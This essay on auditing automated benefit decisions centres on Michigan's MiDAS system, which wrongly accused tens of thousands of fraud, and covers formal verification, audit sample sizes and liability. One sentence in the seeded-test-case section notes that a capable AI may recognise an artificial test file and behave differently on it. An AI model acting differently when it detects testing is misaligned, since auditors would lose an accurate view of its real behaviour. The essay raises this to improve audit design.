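Some parts of a decision about a person are as exact as a theorem. Suppose people whose condition severely limits their ability to work are legally entitled to €1,000 a month, minus 60 cents for every euro they earn above €200. The woman with the damaged spine earned €450 in April by tutoring. She should receive €1,000 − 0.6 × (€450 − €200), or €850.

A programmer might forget the €200 allowance, so that the software deducts 60% of all her earnings and pays her €730. Tests on claimants without earnings would miss the mistake, because the correct and faulty programs both pay them €1,000. A formal proof covers every possible amount of earnings, so nobody could prove that the faulty program follows the formula. The calculation also explains the payment faithfully and is short enough for her to check.

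The proof takes the facts as given, however. If the software counts €1,950 of a stranger's wages as hers, the formula reduces her payment to zero, and the proof is still valid. The agency could also specify that the software must never count a payroll entry with a different date of birth unless a caseworker has confirmed it. This would have prevented the original mistake, but it would not help if the stranger had the same date of birth.

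| Question about her claim | Exact specification? |
|---|---|
| Is €850 the right payment on earnings of €450? | Yes |
| Did the software exclude payroll entries with another date of birth? | Yes |
| Did she have 30 days to reply before her payments stopped? | Yes |
| Is she telling the truth about her pain? | None that people agree on |
| How much help does she need at home? | None that people agree on |
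| Does the agency treat people with her condition fairly? | None that people agree on |

Even the first row involves some judgment, such as whether €100 of her €450 counts as earnings if it repaid her bus fares. If it doesn't, she should get €910. The programmer's choice of reading changes the payment of every claimant like her by €60 a month, and the kernel will accept either. The agency should therefore publish its specification, and claimants should be able to challenge it on appeal. A successful challenge would correct the payments of everyone affected.

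An agency could invent a specification for the fourth row, for example that a claimant is credible if her answers on two forms match. A claimant whose pain varies might write in January that she can walk 50 metres and in March that she can walk 200. Software that marks her as not credible would meet the specification. Formal verification could make matters worse, because officials might take "verified" to mean that the agency had established whether she was honest.

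Fair treatment can be specified in ways that conflict. The agency could require equal refusal rates for people with spinal injuries and people with chronic fatigue, or equal rates of wrongful refusal. Suppose 60% of the first group and 40% of the second are entitled to the benefit. Software that never made a mistake would wrongly refuse nobody in either group, but it would refuse 40% of the first group and 60% of the second. A kernel can check whether a program meets either requirement, but legislators or courts have to choose one.

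The forecast gives her an 83% chance of returning to work, defined as being "in paid work within a year". That definition is exact enough for a proof, but no proof can show from her medical file whether she will return.

For the questions without a specification, an agency could borrow from STOC by limiting how many cases each official signs and requiring the official to explain the decision to the claimant in person and answer her questions. An official who had merely copied the software's reasons would struggle to explain why two different walking distances meant that she was lying. STOC can reject a good theorem after a bad talk without doing much harm, because the paper stays public and its authors can submit it elsewhere, but a claimant can't wait a year for her rent money. If the official can't explain a refusal, the agency should keep paying her while someone else reviews the case.

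## Michigan's false fraud findings: audits and compensation for whole systems

An official who explains a refusal face to face can correct a single case, but Michigan's unemployment agency made the same few mistakes in tens of thousands of cases between 2013 and 2015. It used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to search benefit records for signs of fraud, accuse people and start collecting penalties from them.

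MiDAS did not outperform human reviewers, and a clerk could have found many of its mistakes by phoning the accused. But the mistakes came from rules that applied to everybody, and people can find a faulty rule by testing the whole system, even when the software is more accurate than they are on individual cases.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that the agency paid $47 million for the system and laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the software in detail. A contractor had recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

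MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported for each 13-week quarter. If an employer didn't say which weeks the wages were for, the software divided the total equally across all 13 weeks. Suppose a man earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses his job and truthfully claims benefits for the other nine. MiDAS would record wages of $400 in every week, so all nine claims would look false.

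The software then sent a questionnaire that did not make clear what the agency suspected. It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The software treated anyone who chose "I needed the money" or "Someone else filed my claim for me" as guilty of intentional fraud, even if they had denied giving false information. It did the same to anyone who did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Michigan law defined fraud as intentional, but MiDAS could not determine what a person had intended.

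Many people did not reply because they never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so it accused people who had long ago stopped using their online benefit accounts. Those who had chosen electronic contact got an email that told them to check the account but did not mention fraud. The agency mailed the other questionnaires to the last address it had, even when earlier letters to that address had been returned.

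### Penalties and missed appeals

After a finding of fraud, MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number but often different case numbers. The second accused the person of intentionally misleading the agency but gave no basis for the accusation. The penalty was usually twice the disputed benefits if they were less than $500 and four times if they were more, plus 1% monthly interest. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

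People had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. After that, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. Judge Clay recounts in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) that the plaintiffs claimed the vast majority of those accused found out only after the deadline. Later evidence made this less clear for some of them. Cahoo admitted that she regularly deleted the agency's emails, and someone had opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding.

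Appealing on time did not always stop the agency from collecting. Grant Bauserman protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the agency still took his tax refund six months later, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency then read what he had sent, declared its own findings "null and void" and returned the money. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals had reached more than 26,000 cases by April 2015.

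The state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings decided on appeal were upheld, according to Michigan Public (2016). Gilman quotes a judge who wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, under pressure from a lawsuit, the federal government and the press.

### How many findings were wrong

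The agency later reviewed its findings in several batches. The figures in the table come from the Associated Press (2017) and MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), except for the last row, which comes from a later Associated Press report. The first two rows may overlap.

| Findings reviewed | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by computer, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
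| Made by computer and never appealed, 2017 review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some staff involvement, by May 2017 | about 14,000 | 44% |

According to the District Court, examiners in the review that followed a 2017 settlement overturned every finding that rested on a missing reply. Some of the people accused in those findings may have lied about their wages, but the agency had not shown it. The percentages are therefore a better measure of how many findings lacked proper support than of how many people were honest.

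The last row suggests that human involvement alone doesn't prevent false fraud findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives a slightly higher reversal rate, 47.5%. Staff could decide a case themselves, but they used the same decision rules as the software. In 2017 the legislature required human involvement in every fraud finding. This will do little for a claimant if the human must treat an unanswered questionnaire as an admission of fraud.

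### Why thousands of appeals left the rules in place

In each appeal, a judge decided whether one person had committed fraud. A judge who saw that MiDAS had averaged a man's wages could clear him, but the software could still apply the same formula to other people. The 2017 review covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, made against 49,910 people. Gilman considers individual hearings vital but inadequate against harm on this scale, because due process law developed to restrain human officials.

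The agency should still have treated the results of the appeals as a warning. If judges reject more than nine in ten of the findings they see, somebody should check the findings that never reach them. But the agency had no duty to check, and Gilman cites reports that its managers complained about judges who criticised MiDAS.

Appeals also reveal nothing about mistakes in people's favour, because nobody appeals a penalty for being too small. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a later audit that found the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time and had not programmed its fraud software correctly.

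The District Court found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures "failed to satisfy rudimentary due process requirements", but it refused to let the case proceed as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Class actions seem suited to shared errors, but the court would have had to examine what each person had received and known. Some people had received confusing notices and others none. The averaging formula had harmed some, and a missed questionnaire had harmed others.

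In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw) that the two remaining agency supervisors were immune from the plaintiffs' claims because no earlier case had established that such notices and appeal procedures were unlawful. Gilman reports that two of the contractors settled for $120,000 and $60,000.

Bauserman's separate class action in the state courts did better. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the state could owe damages for taking people's property without due process. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, but an earlier ruling had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024),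 about 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people MiDAS had wrongly accused qualified. A court approved the payments in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued.

### Approval before use

Ben Green proposed what he called institutional oversight, in which agencies would justify an algorithm and its human oversight before using it. An agency would first make its case in writing. After a public review, it could adopt the system only with democratic approval. The agency would have to show that its safeguards work, whereas in Michigan the burden fell on people who had lost their tax refunds.

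MiDAS should have failed at the first step, where the agency would have had to explain how software that compares wage records could distinguish a lie from a misunderstanding, which it could not do. The agency could have found the other faults by testing MiDAS for a month without sending any demands, then phoning the first hundred people it flagged.

Green's procedure works less well for a system that changes often because, as with a judicial AI, an update can alter the system's behaviour after the public has approved it. Repeating the full review for every update would be slow, so an agency would also need tests it can rerun on each new version. Aziz Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision would depend on such tests too.

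In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues warn against requiring the same heavy process for every use of AI. Software that turns a scanned form into text needs much less scrutiny than software that refuses claims. They also point out that the existing human system is poor, since nearly half of refusals in the main American food-benefit programme in 2022 were incorrect or came without proper notice. An agency that rejects a tool with a 5% error rate may therefore leave claimants with a worse human system.

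### Random audits and planted cases

For systems already in use, Martin and colleagues recommend a "human alongside the loop", who regularly checks a random sample of the AI's outputs for correctness and fairness. The sample has to be random because appeals come only from people who know about a decision and have the energy to fight it. Checking also keeps staff in practice. An agency should do more of it when the software decides more by itself.

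An audit can still achieve very little. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier worked with several colleagues on a study of quality review at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals. Because the Board picked draft decisions for review at random, the researchers could compare reviewed decisions with the rest. They found that review made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or courts reversed the decisions, and concluded that the way the Board measured accuracy conflicted with correcting errors. Auditors should therefore be independent of the agency they score.

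Auditors can also plant *seeded test cases*, invented or altered files with known answers, among the real ones. For MiDAS, one file showing a worker with four weeks of wages followed by nine weeks of truthful claims would have been enough to reveal the averaging formula. Another could have tested what happened if a questionnaire came back undelivered.

A person who plants an error knows where it is, so she doesn't need the skill to find it. A tester could add a stranger's payslip to the file of the woman with the damaged spine and see whether the software flags it, even if the software forecasts recovery far better than the tester does. But she can test only for faults she has thought of. A capable AI may also detect that a file is artificial and check it more carefully than usual, so test files should look like real ones.

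### How many decisions an auditor must check

The number depends on the error rate and on how precisely the agency wants to know it. If *p* is the true error rate and *d* is the acceptable margin, an auditor who never makes a mistake needs a random sample of about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

The figure 1.96 comes from the usual requirement that the estimate fall within the margin of the true error rate 95% of the time. For an error rate of 1% and a margin of 0.3 percentage points, the required sample is 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.003², or about 4,200 decisions.

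| True error rate | Margin | Decisions to check |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 7 points | 100 |
| 1% | 0.3 points | 4,200 |
| 1% | 0.15 points | 16,900 |

An audit of 100 cases would have been more than enough in Michigan, and even 20 cases would probably have shown about 17 unsupported findings. Auditing a good system takes many more cases, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many. The total number of decisions has little effect on the size of the audit. An agency that makes 50,000 decisions a year would have to check about 3,900, and one that makes five million would have to check about 4,200.

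An overall error rate can hide much worse results for a small group. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which Gilman also describes, the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and their system was 3.52 times more likely to flag people of foreign descent. One parent facing a demand for repayment could not have known about this disparity. Agencies should therefore publish error rates by group and report wrongful refusals separately from wrongful payments.

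Measuring the error rate for a small group adds to the auditor's work. If people with spinal injuries make up 5% of claimants, a random sample of 4,200 includes about 210 of them. At an error rate of 1%, she would expect to find about two mistakes, too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 2%. To measure the group's error rate as precisely as the overall rate, she would need to check about 4,200 of its members.

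### When the auditor makes mistakes

These sample sizes depend on the auditor always being right. Suppose she catches every error but wrongly faults 5% of correct decisions. In a sample of 4,200 decisions with a true error rate of 1%, she finds all 42 errors but also faults 208 correct decisions. She reports an error rate of about 6%, and five in six of her criticisms are wrong.

A larger sample would only give her a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The agency can correct the result if it knows how she performs. If she catches a share *c* of errors and wrongly faults a share *w* of correct decisions, then

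true error rate = (reported rate − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

With *c* at 100% and *w* at 5%, a reported rate of 5.95% becomes 0.95/95, or 1%. But the correction is very sensitive to *w*. If the agency knows only that *w* is between 4.5% and 5.5%, the true error rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.5%. To measure *w* to within half a point, the auditor would have to judge about 7,300 decisions that the agency already knows to be correct.

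The competence gap therefore affects audits too. A caseworker who forecasts recovery less accurately than the model cannot judge it well just by checking a random sample of its forecasts. She needs ground truth that does not depend on her own forecast.

### Where the right answers can come from

Later events can show whether some forecasts were right, such as whether a claimant would return to work, but refusing a claim can itself push someone back to work. An agency could address this by paying a small random group of the people the model would refuse. Paying 200 of them €850 a month for a year would cost about €2 million and would show what happens to such people when they have an income.

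Other answers come from evidence the software did not use. An employer's weekly payslips would have shown whether a worker in Michigan earned wages while claiming benefits. Auditors can request such records for a sample of claims even if they can't for every claim. When a payment is calculated by exact rules, they can recompute it with a formally verified program.

None of these methods can establish how much help the woman needs at home, because people disagree about the correct answer. An auditor can still check whether the software treats similar claimants alike, for example by giving it two copies of a file that differ only in the claimant's religion, as researchers did with loan applications. Consistent treatment may still be too harsh on everyone, so someone with public authority has to decide how generous the rule should be.

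### Making the organisation prove its case or pay

Putting the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the system requires even less of a reviewer, who overturns any decision the organisation cannot support. Carr reports that when people in Michigan challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for them. A tribunal that applied this rule would have had to cancel the penalties, and would not have needed to investigate anyone's wages.

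The rule works less well for forecasts. An agency could defend its 83% estimate by showing that the model is usually right, but that would be little evidence that it has this woman's facts right. The law could require the agency to prove both that the model is accurate for people like her and that every fact it relied on is true. The tribunal could check those facts without making its own forecast.

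Under *strict liability*, an organisation pays for the harm its wrong decisions cause even if it took reasonable care. Suppose an agency makes 50,000 decisions a year, gets 2% wrong and owes €3,000 for each mistake. It owes €3 million a year, so it has good reason to spend €500,000 on a change that would halve its errors. Its engineers can look for the best change, and no caseworker has to outperform the software.

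This incentive depends on somebody finding the mistakes. If only 200 of the 1,000 people come forward, the agency pays €600,000. The change would then save just €300,000 a year, and the agency would probably leave the software as it is. Legislators could instead charge the agency based on an independent audit's estimate of the number of errors. The agency would pay the victims it can identify and put the rest of the money into a fund for tracing others.

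### European and British proposals

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to show fault, so this was not strict liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

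The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers part of the gap. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software will not have to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses, so it would not help a worker who loses €10,000 because an agency's software falsely accuses him of fraud. He could seek compensation under the GDPR if the agency broke data protection law, but an agency can follow that law and still reach a wrong decision.

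In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have less power and are not best placed to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee, drawn from both houses of Parliament, wants responsibility to rest with "those who are best able" to prevent harm. In September, it called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

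The committee's argument is convincing for a council that buys access to a large AI model, because the council cannot inspect the model's training or repair it. The argument is less convincing for Michigan. According to the 2023 appeals court ruling, agency staff drafted many of the forms that MiDAS sent, including the questionnaire. A developer could not have stopped the agency from knowingly using out-of-date addresses. A sensible law would let the injured person claim the full amount from either organisation and let the two divide the bill, since a claimant can't be expected to work out which of them caused the error.

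### Automatic payments and reversal on request

Compensation is slow if every victim must prove exactly what they lost. EU law has long required airlines to pay passengers fixed sums for long delays, regardless of their individual losses. An agency could likewise pay a fixed amount whenever it reverses a decision, and allow larger claims from people who lost more. Bridge Michigan reports that the Michigan settlement paid substantially more to people who had suffered a "traumatic life event".

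Fixed sums work best for common and fairly similar losses. Carr describes people who lost homes to foreclosure, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later. Many were already short of money, so it is hard to prove how much of this harm MiDAS caused. A standard payment would also be far too small for some of them. Automatic compensation needs a deadline as well as an amount. The Dutch government promised victims up to €30,000 each, but Gilman reports that the payments were delayed.

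The agency can undo some decisions when the affected person asks. It could restore a claimant's payments immediately and investigate afterwards, so that nobody has to judge her case in a hurry. This becomes expensive as the software improves, because fewer of the claimants it refuses are entitled to the money. Suppose 100 refused claimants ask for their payments back and each gets €850 a month for three months. If ten were entitled to the money, the agency pays €229,500 to the other 90, or about €23,000 for every person it protects. If only two were entitled, that cost rises to about €125,000.

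The agency could recover some of this later, but Michigan's trouble began with chasing poor people for overpayments. In 2025 the state settled another case for $55 million with more than 23,000 workers (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit*, 2025). Gilman says the plaintiffs had to repay benefits before the agency resolved their appeals. Reversal on request is therefore better suited to decisions that are easy to undo, such as a temporary hold on an account, than to decisions about months of income.

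### What money and averages leave out

Liability can also make an agency too lenient, because if it pays damages only for wrongful refusals, it can save money by approving doubtful claims. Bridge Michigan describes an audit that found Michigan had also made over $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or living in nursing homes. Auditors should therefore count both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. Damages paid by a public agency also come from taxpayers, so the officials who chose the system may hardly notice the expense.

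Audits are cheap by comparison. If each check takes an hour, two or three people can complete 4,200 in a year. Checks that require an employer's records or a new medical examination cost much more, and a small town with one AI tool could not afford them. Several towns that use the same tool could share an audit, as long as they also test how each town uses it.

The more basic objection is that a person has a claim to be heard about her own case. A 1% error rate does not justify refusing to hear a woman whose file contains a stranger's wages. She knows the wages are not hers, but an auditor may never discover this, because her file might not be in the sample. An agency that budgets for compensation may also come to treat false accusations as an ordinary expense. Her claim is even stronger when the agency accuses her of fraud, because it is calling her dishonest, and paying her €3,000 does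 not withdraw the accusation. Someone at the agency has to hear her answer, correct the record and tell every employer, landlord or credit agency that received the accusation that it was false.
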